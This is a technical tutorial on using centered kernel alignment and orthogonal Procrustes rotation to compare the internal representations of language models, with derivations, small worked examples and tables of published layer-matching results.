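# Centered kernel alignment and Procrustes rotation for comparing the internal representations of language models

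## Why hidden states from two models cannot be compared directly

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and orthogonal Procrustes rotation are two methods for measuring how similar the internal representations of two neural networks are. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, records the numbers each one computes on the way to its output, and checks whether the two sets of numbers share a structure. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA and tested it mostly on image classifiers. Procrustes rotation came into use a little earlier, to align word vectors from different languages. Researchers now apply both methods to language models. For example, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models develop similar internal representations even when each has learned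 a single language from its own body of text.

The question needs special methods because two separately trained networks have no common coordinate system.

### Hidden states and the matrices X and Y

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the hidden state is its value at one token position after a given layer. The hidden state contains d numbers, where d is the model's width.

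Suppose model A has a width of 1,280 and model B a width of 4,096. We give both the same 500 prompts and keep one hidden state per model for each prompt, such as the one at the last token after a middle layer. Stacking these states as rows gives two prompt-matched matrices, X with 500 rows and 1,280 columns, and Y with 500 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row of X comes from the same prompt as the same-numbered row of Y, but the columns have no such correspondence. Most of Y's columns could not be paired one-to-one with columns of X, and equal widths would not establish a correspondence either.

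### Why coordinate 17 has no fixed meaning

Hidden states from two models cannot be compared directly because every part of a transformer that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix of learned weights (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*). One can therefore rotate the whole residual stream and compensate by building the opposite rotation into the weights that read from it.

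*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to change a model's hidden states without changing the function it computes. Let Q be an orthogonal map, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Multiplying the token vectors and every matrix that writes to the residual stream by Q turns each hidden state h into Qh. Multiplying every matrix that reads from the stream by Q transposed undoes Q. The hidden state is normalized before it is read, which in many models (those with RMSNorm) means dividing it by its root-mean-square size. Q does not change a vector's length, so it does not affect this division, and the new model computes exactly the same function as the old one.

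RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each coordinate. These gains do not commute with a rotation, so one must first fold them into the weights that come next. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which singles out one direction in the space. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, converts LayerNorm models into an equivalent RMSNorm form and then relies on the invariance, which it states as a theorem.

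Elhage and colleagues also applied a random rotation to a trained transformer whose normalization had no preferred direction. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation, and it changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds.

We can rotate model B into a model B′ that gives the same output for every prompt. Coordinate 17 of the hidden state in B′ is then a mixture of all 4,096 coordinates in B. If we compared the two models coordinate by coordinate, we would conclude that they had little in common, even though they behave identically. The same method therefore can't tell us how similar two different models, A and B, are.

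For example, two models with hidden states of width two might be given the same three prompts. In the first model, the hidden states are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second, they are (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), which form the same triangle rotated by 90 degrees. The first coordinates are 2, −1, −1 in one model and 0, −1, 1 in the other, and their correlation is zero, but the distances between the prompts are √10, √10 and 2 in both models.

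Two models fine-tuned from the same base model can be an exception, because they start with the same coordinates and may well keep them. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that the weights of copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights could be averaged without increasing the loss, which would be surprising if their coordinates had diverged.

### Centering, the Frobenius norm and the singular value decomposition

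Three pieces of linear algebra recur in everything that follows.

Centering a matrix means subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that the hidden states average to zero. Without centering, a large offset shared by all prompts can obscure the differences between them. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, but it takes that mean over the entries of a single hidden state rather than across prompts. The three points above are already centered, since each column sums to zero.

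The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, just as the length of a vector is. For the three points, the sum is 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so the norm is √8. An orthogonal map does not change the norm.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix X as a product UΣVᵀ. For a centered table of hidden states, the columns of V are perpendicular directions in the hidden space, ordered from most to least spread of the cloud. Σ holds the singular values, which measure the spread along each direction and are never negative. U gives each prompt's position along each direction, in rescaled units. The three points have singular values √6 along the horizontal axis and √2 along the vertical. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to its squared Frobenius norm, which is 8 here. Dividing a squared singular value by n − 1, where n is the number of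 rows, gives the variance of the cloud along that direction. The rank is the number of singular values above zero.

### What a similarity measure may ignore

A usable measure has to give B and B′ the same score, so some changes to the hidden states must not affect its score, and whoever designs the measure has to choose how many.

| Change to the hidden states | What survives among the prompts |
|---|---|
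| Permutation (the columns change order) | All distances and angles, and each column's list of values under a new number |
| Orthogonal map | All distances and angles |
| Uniform scaling (one factor for every entry) | All angles, and the ratios between distances |
| Invertible linear map | Only the linear dependences between rows |

Permutations are a special case of orthogonal maps, which are a special case of invertible linear maps. A measure that is unchanged by both rotations and the rescaling of individual coordinates is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition breaks any such map into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation.

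Kornblith and colleagues reject a reasonable argument, which they credit to earlier work, that a similarity score should not change under any invertible linear transformation. If a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W leaves the layer's output unchanged for any invertible A. The network works as before, so the argument concludes that the score should stay the same. They disagree because scale carries information. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest spread). The distances between examples depend mostly on these components, so they are similar across networks too. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest directions and to two that match only in their smallest. Training also depends on scale, because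 gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most.

The argument from A and A⁻¹ holds for a layer that reads its input directly, but transformer layers read the residual stream after normalization. A general linear map A changes the lengths of different hidden states by different factors, so applying A⁻¹ after RMSNorm does not undo it, as it would if A were a rotation. In general, only orthogonal maps of the hidden states can preserve the whole model's function.

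### Theorem 1: too few prompts

The most damaging objection to ignoring all invertible linear maps is that a similarity measure that does so gives the same score to different tables whenever their rank equals their number of rows. Let Y and N be two tables with n rows and p columns, both of rank n, which requires p to be at least n. If a similarity measure s satisfies s(YA, X) = s(Y, X) for every table Y, any invertible A and any X, then s(Y, X) = s(N, X).

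Y, from model B, has 500 rows and 4,096 columns, and its rows span 500 dimensions of the hidden space. Adding 3,596 rows below Y that span the remaining dimensions gives a square, invertible matrix Y′. N can be extended to N′ in the same way. The matrix A = Y′⁻¹N′ is then invertible, and Y′A = N′. The top 500 rows of Y′ and N′ are Y and N, so YA = N. A measure unchanged by multiplication by A therefore gives Y and N the same score.

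Now let N be a table of random numbers. N almost certainly has full rank, so model B's hidden states and pure noise receive the same similarity to model A. Centering limits the rank to 499, because the rows of a centered table sum to zero. The theorem then no longer strictly applies, but the same construction still works because all centered tables of rank 499 have the same column space. More prompts help only once they outnumber the dimensions of the wider model. With 2,000 prompts, the 1,280 columns of model A can no longer span the available space, but the 4,096 columns of model B still do, and one such model is enough to make the score uninformative.

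This problem mainly affects canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of X's columns and of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, then finds further such pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the correlations CCA finds, so with 500 prompts and these two widths, they are perfect whatever the hidden states contain.

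The theorem does not apply to measures that are invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling, because these operations can turn one arrangement of 500 points into another only if the distances between points in the two arrangements are proportional.

How much this matters in practice depends on the number of rows. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different random weights and tested how often each measure matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA succeeded 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. On transformers trained to translate English into German, all the measures did reasonably well, and the better version of CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points measured within the layer. That test used 75,804 tokens as rows, more than are usually available. This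 suggests that CCA is sound enough when rows are plentiful, and the theorem explains why it is useless with a few hundred prompts.

### How far the argument holds for models trained with Adam

Kornblith and colleagues' second argument for ignoring rotations concerns training. If a network learns by plain gradient descent, and its initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws, then a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training trajectories, although an arbitrary linear map can change it. Every rotated version of the trained network was therefore equally likely, and the orientation a run ends in is due to chance.

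Language models are usually trained with Adam instead, an optimizer that divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of how large that coordinate's gradients have been. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent, under which rotating the parameters also rotates the gradient, each step and the whole training path. Adam lacks this property because it squares each entry of the gradient separately. For example, squaring the entries of (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (1.41, 0), but rotating first and then squaring gives (2, 0). In the paper's experiments, a small GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly when Adam worked in a randomly rotated parameter space.

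Singh works out that training with Adam preserves the symmetry under reordering coordinates and flipping their signs, but not under general rotations. He trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head (the component that moves information between token positions). Under gradient descent, the two models stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of weights that determine attention differed by 56% in relative Frobenius norm. This is a single-author preprint on small models, and the rotations were inside the heads, not in the residual stream. However, the residual stream shows traces of the same effect. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained one 12-million-parameter model twice,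 and only the version trained with Adam developed a few coordinates with unusually large values.

So the argument still holds in part. Because of the architecture, a rotation leaves a finished model's function unchanged whichever optimizer trained it. Coordinate numbers also remain arbitrary, because reordering the coordinates makes no difference to Adam, so there is still no reason to expect coordinate 17 of one model to match coordinate 17 of another. But the orientation is not purely accidental. In an Adam-trained model, some features probably lie along single coordinates, and a measure that ignores rotations discards that information. This loss seems acceptable when the question is how the models arrange prompts, but studying individual coordinates requires a different tool.

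### Two ways around the missing coordinates

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, distinguishes measuring how far two systems agree from bringing their representations into a shared space. CKA measures agreement. Within each model, it takes the inner products between the hidden states for all pairs of prompts, which a rotation cannot change, and compares the two resulting tables. It never compares a hidden state of model A with one of model B. With 500 prompts, both tables are 500 by 500, so the models' different widths don't prevent the comparison.

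Procrustes rotation looks for the orthogonal map that brings one model's hidden states as close as possible to the other's, prompt by prompt. The distance that remains after the best fit shows how much the two arrangements differ. Researchers can also use the map itself, as Zhou and colleagues did to place hidden states from an English model inside a German one.

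## How centered kernel alignment is computed

Linear CKA takes two matrices, one from each model, whose rows correspond to the same prompts, and returns a number between 0 and 1. We center the columns of each matrix, form a Gram matrix for each model, take the inner product of the two Gram matrices, and divide by the product of their norms. Researchers in kernel learning devised CKA before it was used on neural networks (Alvarez, *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*). They used it to compare kernels, which are functions that score how alike two inputs are. Statisticians know the linear version as the RV coefficient.

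### The four steps on four prompts

Suppose two models of width two receive the same four prompts. Their hidden states form the matrices X and Z.

| Prompt | Row of X | Row of Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

Every column already sums to zero, so centering changes nothing here.

The Gram matrix of X is K = XXᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the hidden states for prompts i and j. For prompts 1 and 2, the inner product of each hidden state with itself is 4, and the inner product between the two is −4. For prompts 3 and 4, these values are 1 and −1. All other entries are zero because the hidden states for the first two prompts are at right angles to those for the last two. The Gram matrix of Z, which we call L, has these values swapped between the two pairs, so they are 1 and −1 for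 prompts 1 and 2, and 4 and −4 for prompts 3 and 4.

To take the inner product of K and L, we multiply each entry of K by the entry of L in the same position and add the results. Eight positions are non-zero in both tables, and each contributes 4, so the total is 32. Dividing by (n − 1)², which is 9 for four prompts, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), about 3.56. Statisticians introduced HSIC to test whether two sets of variables are independent. It is large when prompts that are close together in one model tend to be close together in the other.

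HSIC depends on the scale of the hidden states. If we doubled every number in X, K and the HSIC would both grow by a factor of four, though the arrangement of the prompts would be the same. CKA removes this dependence:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. The inner product of K with itself is 4 × 16 + 4 × 1 = 68, and the inner product of L with itself is also 68, so CKA is 32/68, or about 0.47.

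Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables. A cosine can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if one table is a positive multiple of the other, so the two sets of hidden states have the same shape up to rotation and scale. The cosine can't be negative here because the numerator is a sum of squares, as the next derivation shows.

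We can check on the same numbers that CKA is invariant to rotation. Rotating X by 90 degrees gives the rows (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The inner products between prompts stay the same, so the Gram matrix is still K and the CKA between X and its rotated copy is 68/68 = 1. The Gram matrix is unchanged under any orthogonal map Q, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also gives X and Z a score of 1, although Z is not a rotated copy of X. The first column of Z is half that of X, and the second is twice that of X. Corresponding columns are therefore perfectly correlated, and CCA depends only on correlations. In X, however, prompts 1 and 2 lie twice as far apart as prompts 3 and 4, while in Z they lie half as far apart. CKA and Procrustes similarity are both sensitive to this difference, and Procrustes similarity is 0.8 for this pair.

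### What centering removes

Centering prevents a shared offset from distorting the score. In the four-prompt example, suppose we add 10 to the first coordinate of every hidden state in both models. The distances between prompts do not change, but if we skip centering, the score rises from 0.47 to 0.995. Every entry of each Gram matrix is now about 100, so the two matrices have almost the same direction regardless of the smaller differences between their entries.

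Centering the columns of X before forming the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ gives the same result as forming K first and then subtracting its row means and column means. Let H be the identity matrix minus the n × n matrix whose entries are all 1/n. Multiplying X by H from the left subtracts the column means, and HKH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ. Code for CKA often centers K instead of X because this also works for kernels that have no convenient list of features.

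In *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, Alvarez (2026) proves two facts that make the centered Gram matrix easier to interpret. Centering on both sides leaves the distance between every pair of prompts unchanged. If we multiply the matrix of squared distances between prompts by −1/2 and center it on both sides, we get exactly the centered linear Gram matrix. Linear CKA therefore depends only on the distances between prompts within each model.

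This also connects CKA to representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that tabulates how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are, then compares the tables for two brains, or for a brain and a network. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) notes that typical implementations of the two methods give different numbers, and shows that adding a centering step to representational similarity analysis makes them largely equivalent.

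### The same score from the features

The Gram matrices have n² entries, so they become unwieldy as the number of prompts grows. A second formula gives the same score from matrices that are much smaller when n is large. Let X and Y be any two centered matrices with rows matched by prompt, let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and write ‖M‖ for the Frobenius norm of a matrix M.

The sum of the products of matching entries of K and L equals the trace of KL (the sum of its diagonal entries), because both tables are symmetric. A trace does not change when we move the last factor of a product to the front. So

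tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = tr((YᵀX)(YᵀX)ᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

The last equality holds because the trace of any matrix times its own transpose is the sum of its squared entries. Setting Y equal to X in the same argument gives ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, and likewise for Y, which takes care of the denominator. The result is the feature form of linear CKA:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

In the example, XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, ZᵀZ has 2 and 8, and ZᵀX has 4 and 4, with zeros elsewhere. The numerator is 16 + 16 = 32 and the denominator is √68 × √68 = 68, as before.

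In the feature form, each entry of YᵀX, divided by n − 1, is the covariance between one coordinate of model A and one coordinate of model B. Linear HSIC is the sum of the squares of these covariances. It is zero when no coordinate of one model is linearly correlated with any coordinate of the other, which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, suppose two models of width one are given the same three prompts, and the first has hidden states −1, 0 and 1 while the second has 1, 0 and 1. The second model's states are the squares of the first's, but their linear CKA is zero.

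The Gram form takes less computation when the number of prompts n is small relative to the models' widths d₁ and d₂, and the feature form takes less when n is large. Filling the two Gram matrices takes n²(d₁ + d₂) multiplications, and the three products in the feature form take n(d₁² + d₂² + d₁d₂). Symmetry reduces both counts somewhat. The counts are equal at n = 1.5d for two models of equal width d, and at about 4,400 prompts for widths of 1,280 and 4,096. With those two widths and 500 prompts, the Gram form needs about 1.3 billion multiplications and the feature form about 11.8 billion. With 20,000 prompts, the Gram form needs more than four times as many multiplications as the feature form, and its two matrices hold 800 million numbers, compared with about 24 million for the feature form.

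### Data that does not fit in memory

The products in the feature form are sums over prompts, so one can run the prompts through both models in batches. Each batch adds to running totals of YᵀX, XᵀX, YᵀY and the column sums, and the effect of the means is subtracted at the end. For linear CKA between language models of ordinary width, this gives the exact score in a single pass over the prompts.

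Using feature tables doesn't help when a layer is so wide that the tables themselves are too large, or when the kernel is not linear. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, had this memory problem with wide and deep image networks and proposed minibatch CKA, which computes the three HSIC terms on each batch, averages each term over all batches, and then takes the ratio. Averaging the CKA scores of individual batches would give a different result, because an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

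Nguyen and colleagues also replace the plain HSIC formula with an unbiased estimator, because the plain one is inflated when a batch has few rows. This estimator is an average over all groups of four different examples, and their proof that the method converges relies on this. When we split the data into batches at random, every group of four has the same chance of landing together in one batch, so the expected batch average equals the value for the whole dataset. Repeating the random split brings the average closer to that value. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through their test set ten times.

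In practice the batch size seems to matter little. *Objectives Matter* (2023), which compared image transformers trained with different objectives, used batches of 32 drawn from 1,024 examples. It tested batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and found no noticeable difference. The ratio as a whole still has a small bias because, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out, CKA has no unbiased estimator, although HSIC does.

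Another option is to use blocks only for reading and writing the data. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) computed the Gram matrix for 25,000 samples in blocks of rows, joined the blocks, and applied the estimator once to the full matrix. This avoids the approximation but requires storing 625 million entries per model.

### Agreement along high-variance directions counts most

A third way to write linear CKA shows how much each direction in the hidden space contributes. In the singular value decomposition of X, let uᵢ be the column of U that holds the prompts' positions along direction i, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be the squared singular value. Then K is the sum of the tables λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. Write L in the same way, with values μⱼ and position vectors wⱼ. The inner product of uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ is (uᵢ · wⱼ)², so

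CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The prompts' positions along each direction are centered and scaled to length one, so (uᵢ · wⱼ)² is the squared correlation between their positions along direction i of model A and direction j of model B. CKA compares every direction of one model with every direction of the other and weights each squared correlation by the product of the two variances. If one shared direction has a tenth of the variance of another in both models, it has a hundredth of the weight. When a single direction carries nearly all the variance in each model, the score is approximately the squared correlation between those two directions.

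In the four-prompt example, X has λ = 8 along the direction that separates prompts 1 and 2, and λ = 2 along the direction that separates prompts 3 and 4. Z has the same two directions with the λ values swapped. The numerator is 8 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 32 and the denominator is 8² + 2² = 68, so CKA is about 0.47. The mean squared correlation from CCA uses the same squared correlations without the weights. It is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, because each direction of X is perfectly correlated with a direction of Z.

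Weighting by variance is the main reason to prefer CKA to CCA. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports that CCA tends to put too much emphasis on noisy directions with little variance. But variance is an imperfect guide to importance. The same researchers joined the lower part of one image network to the upper part of another through a linear map and restricted how many directions the map could carry. They found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much information it held. A network can therefore rely on a direction with little variance, and whether the other model shares that direction will hardly affect the CKA score.

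The algebra allows other weightings. Kornblith and colleagues describe a family of measures that replaces each λ with λ/(λ + κ), where κ is a constant. With κ = 0, every direction has weight one, and the measure is CCA up to a constant that depends on the two widths. As κ grows, the weights become proportional to λ and the measure approaches linear CKA. For X and Z, the score is 1 at κ = 0, about 0.90 at κ = 2 and about 0.69 at κ = 8, and it approaches 0.47 as κ grows further. Kornblith and colleagues judged the family less useful for exploration because the researcher has to choose κ, and they left open whether another weighting would work better than CKA's.

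### The radial basis function kernel

The inner product is only one way to score how alike two hidden states are. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical hidden states and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, with the bandwidth σ controlling how quickly it falls. Kernel CKA fills K and L with these values, centers the rows and columns of both tables, and computes the same ratio as before. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples so that the result doesn't depend on the scale of the hidden states.

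For X and Z, the median distance between prompts is √5 in both models, and the score depends heavily on the bandwidth.

| Bandwidth, in median distances | CKA of X and Z |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| Linear kernel | 0.47 |

The perfect score at a bandwidth setting of 0.2 is an artifact. The bandwidth is so small that each prompt is similar only to itself, which makes both Gram matrices almost the identity matrix. Any two tables of well-separated points would also score 1.

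As σ grows, the RBF score approaches the linear one, and Alvarez's paper on the large-bandwidth limit proves that it always does. When σ is large, the exponential is close to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²). Centering removes the constant 1 and leaves a multiple of the centered table of squared distances, which is proportional to the centered linear Gram matrix. The difference between the two scores shrinks in proportion to (ρ/σ)², where σ is measured in median distances and ρ, the eccentricity, is the largest distance between two examples divided by the median distance. In the example, ρ is about 1.8.

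Alvarez recommends choosing a bandwidth below ρ to capture nonlinear structure, because well above ρ the RBF kernel captures little that the linear kernel would miss. In high-dimensional spaces, the distances between points tend to become nearly equal, which moves ρ towards 1. Outliers raise ρ, because one distant hidden state increases the largest distance but barely changes the median.

### The layer-matching test

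Much of CKA's early popularity came from a layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues ran on ten image networks trained from different seeds. For a given layer in one network, a measure succeeds if it gives the corresponding layer in another network the highest similarity score. The table gives the results for all the measures, and its last column covers the translation transformers. Their encoders have 12 sublayers, and the hidden states are taken from the residual stream right after a sublayer adds its update.

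| Measure | Image networks, % matched | Transformers, residual stream, % matched |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| CCA after dropping small components (better of two versions) | 15.1 | 84.7 |
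| CCA with weighted correlations | 11.1 | 87.0 |

On the image networks, guessing would succeed about one time in nine, so CCA did little or no better than chance, while linear regression found nearly half of the matches. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, found only 22.2%, so most of CKA's accuracy comes from that normalization step. Presumably, without it, a layer with large hidden states has a large HSIC with almost every other layer and is often wrongly chosen as the match.

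Every measure passed on the transformers, where random guessing would succeed one time in twelve. In the residual stream, however, linear CKA ranked second to last.

In the transformer's residual stream, CKA with an RBF kernel of bandwidth 0.4 matched 98.1% of sublayers, while linear CKA matched 73.6%. Other bandwidths did less well, and the best result could be partly luck. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and Csiszárik and colleagues cite this finding when they use only the linear kernel, as much of the literature does. But most comparisons of language models use hidden states from the residual stream, so it seems worth computing CKA with both kernels before relying on either.

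The test only checks whether the highest score falls on the right layer, so a measure could pass even if all its scores were far too high. It also uses only networks of the same design, for which the right answer is known in advance.

### Why two programs can give different scores

Researchers who report "CKA" may have computed quite different quantities. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code released with five papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA. The versions differ in the kernel, the formula used to estimate HSIC, and whether the program returns the cosine or the corresponding angle. Some researchers prefer the angle because it satisfies the axioms of a distance.

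To see how much the choice of version matters, Cloos and colleagues generated random tables with 40 rows and 20 columns, made copies with increasing amounts of noise, and scored each pair with every version. The scores for a single pair varied widely across versions. Versions with the same name gave inconsistent scores when the name left out the kernel, the estimator or the scoring convention.

X and Z show the same effect on a scale small enough to recompute.

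| Kernel | HSIC estimator | Scoring | X against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain | Cosine | 0.47 |
| Linear | Plain | Angle | 1.08 radians |
| Linear | Pairs of different prompts only, after centering | Cosine | 0.47 |
| Linear | Unbiased | Cosine | 1.00 |
| RBF, bandwidth of one median distance | Plain | Cosine | 0.72 |

The unbiased estimator needs at least four rows, and with only four it cannot distinguish these two arrangements, so it gives 1.00. With hundreds of prompts, the estimators usually give much closer values, though how close depends on the data.

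A reader who knows whether a paper reports CKA as a cosine or an angle can convert between the two, since every angle corresponds to exactly one cosine. Identical tables, for example, score 1 as a cosine and 0 as an angle. Differences in the kernel and the estimator are harder to correct for. Cloos and colleagues plotted versions of CKA against one another across many datasets and found no consistent relation that would convert one into another, so a score of 0.72 from one paper and 0.47 from another may come from the same hidden states.

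A paper that reports CKA has to state the kernel, the estimator and the scoring convention. For an RBF kernel, it must also give the bandwidth and its units, because the formula varies between papers. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* (Williams, 2025) divides the squared distance by a length scale ℓ, while Kornblith and colleagues divide it by 2σ², so setting the parameter to 1 gives a different kernel in each.

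## How a Procrustes rotation is fitted and scored

Unlike CKA, Procrustes rotation maps one model's hidden states, X, into the same space as the other's, Y, by finding the orthogonal map Q that brings XQ as close as possible to Y. Researchers first used it in factor analysis to match tables of factor loadings, and later to compare shapes, as Crosilla recounts in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*. The method is named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed.

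### Deriving the best map

Schönemann (1966), in *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, asked which orthogonal Q minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of squared distances between each rotated hidden state and its partner. Assume for now that both tables have the same width and centered columns. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

The first term is ‖X‖² rather than ‖XQ‖² because an orthogonal map does not change the norm. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best map maximizes the trace.

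Let XᵀY = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σᵢ. Moving a factor around inside the trace gives

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ΣVᵀQᵀU) = Σᵢ σᵢwᵢᵢ

where wᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of W = VᵀQᵀU. W is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length one, and no entry can exceed 1. The singular values are never negative, so the trace is at most the sum of the σᵢ. It reaches that maximum when W is the identity matrix, which means

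Q = UVᵀ

The residual, the squared distance that remains after the fit, is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σᵢσᵢ. The fit needs no iterative search, and most of the computation is one decomposition of a matrix as wide as the hidden states.

An earlier solution by Green worked only for matrices of full column rank, and Schönemann removed that restriction. Comparing language models requires the more general solution, because a table with 500 prompts and 4,096 columns can't have full column rank. Some singular values of XᵀY are then zero, and Q is arbitrary along the corresponding directions, so several maps leave the same residual. With so few prompts, a rotation can also match accidental patterns, so anyone who intends to use the map needs to test it on held-out prompts.

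In the four-prompt example, the rows of X were (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those of Z were (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The product XᵀZ has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both singular values are 4 and Q is the identity. No rotation brings X closer to Z than it already is. Both tables have a squared norm of 10, so the residual is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. Subtracting Z from X directly also gives 4, since each prompt's two hidden states are one unit apart and the residual sums the four squared distances.

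The fit reduces the distance more if we start from the copy of X that we rotated by 90 degrees, with rows (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Its squared distance from Z is 20. Its product with Z has first row (0, −4) and second row (4, 0). The singular values are again 4 and 4, and Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the rotated copy by Q gives back X, and the squared distance falls from 20 to 4.

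### From the residual to a similarity score

A residual of 4 means little without knowing how large the hidden states are. Procrustes similarity divides the sum of the singular values by the two norms:

Procrustes similarity = Σᵢσᵢ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

For X and Z, the score is 8/10 = 0.80. The score is the cosine of the angle between XQ and Y when we treat each table as one long vector. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if XQ is a positive multiple of Y.

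The Procrustes similarity s also measures how well X predicts Y after rotation and scaling. Schönemann and Carroll added the scaling factor in 1970, multiplying XQ by a constant c before the comparison. The best c is Σᵢσᵢ/‖X‖², which gives a residual of (1 − s²)‖Y‖². For the four prompts, c is 0.8 and the residual falls from 4 to 3.6. This is 36% of the squared norm of Z, so more than a third of the variance is unexplained even though the similarity is 0.80.

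The best scale from Z to X is also 0.8, rather than 1/0.8, because least squares shrinks an imperfect prediction in either direction. Dividing both tables by their norms avoids the need to choose a direction.

### Centering and reflections

The map can include an offset as well as a rotation. For any Q, the offset that minimizes the squared distance moves the mean of XQ onto the mean of Y. Centering both tables before the fit has the same effect.

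Without centering, the rotation can fail badly. Suppose we add 10 to the first coordinate of every row of X and 10 to the second coordinate of every row of Z, so that the two models have large offsets in different directions. The uncentered similarity is 0.98, which is high because of the offsets. The fitted map is a turn of almost 90 degrees, which carries one offset onto the other but puts the prompts in the wrong places. If we then subtract the means, the squared distance between the two arrangements is 19.7, compared with 4 for the map fitted after centering.

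Hidden states of real language models can look much like this. In *Rotate2Think*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026) fitted a rotation within a single model, from its average hidden state over a question to its average hidden state over its written reasoning about that question. Within each set, the vectors had an average cosine of about 0.93 with their mean, but the two means had a cosine of only about 0.66 with each other. They therefore centered both sets before fitting. To apply the map to a new question, they subtracted the first mean, rotated, and added the second. The predicted vectors had a cosine above 0.96 with the real ones, but this is weaker evidence for the rotation than it seems, because always predicting the second mean would score about 0.93.

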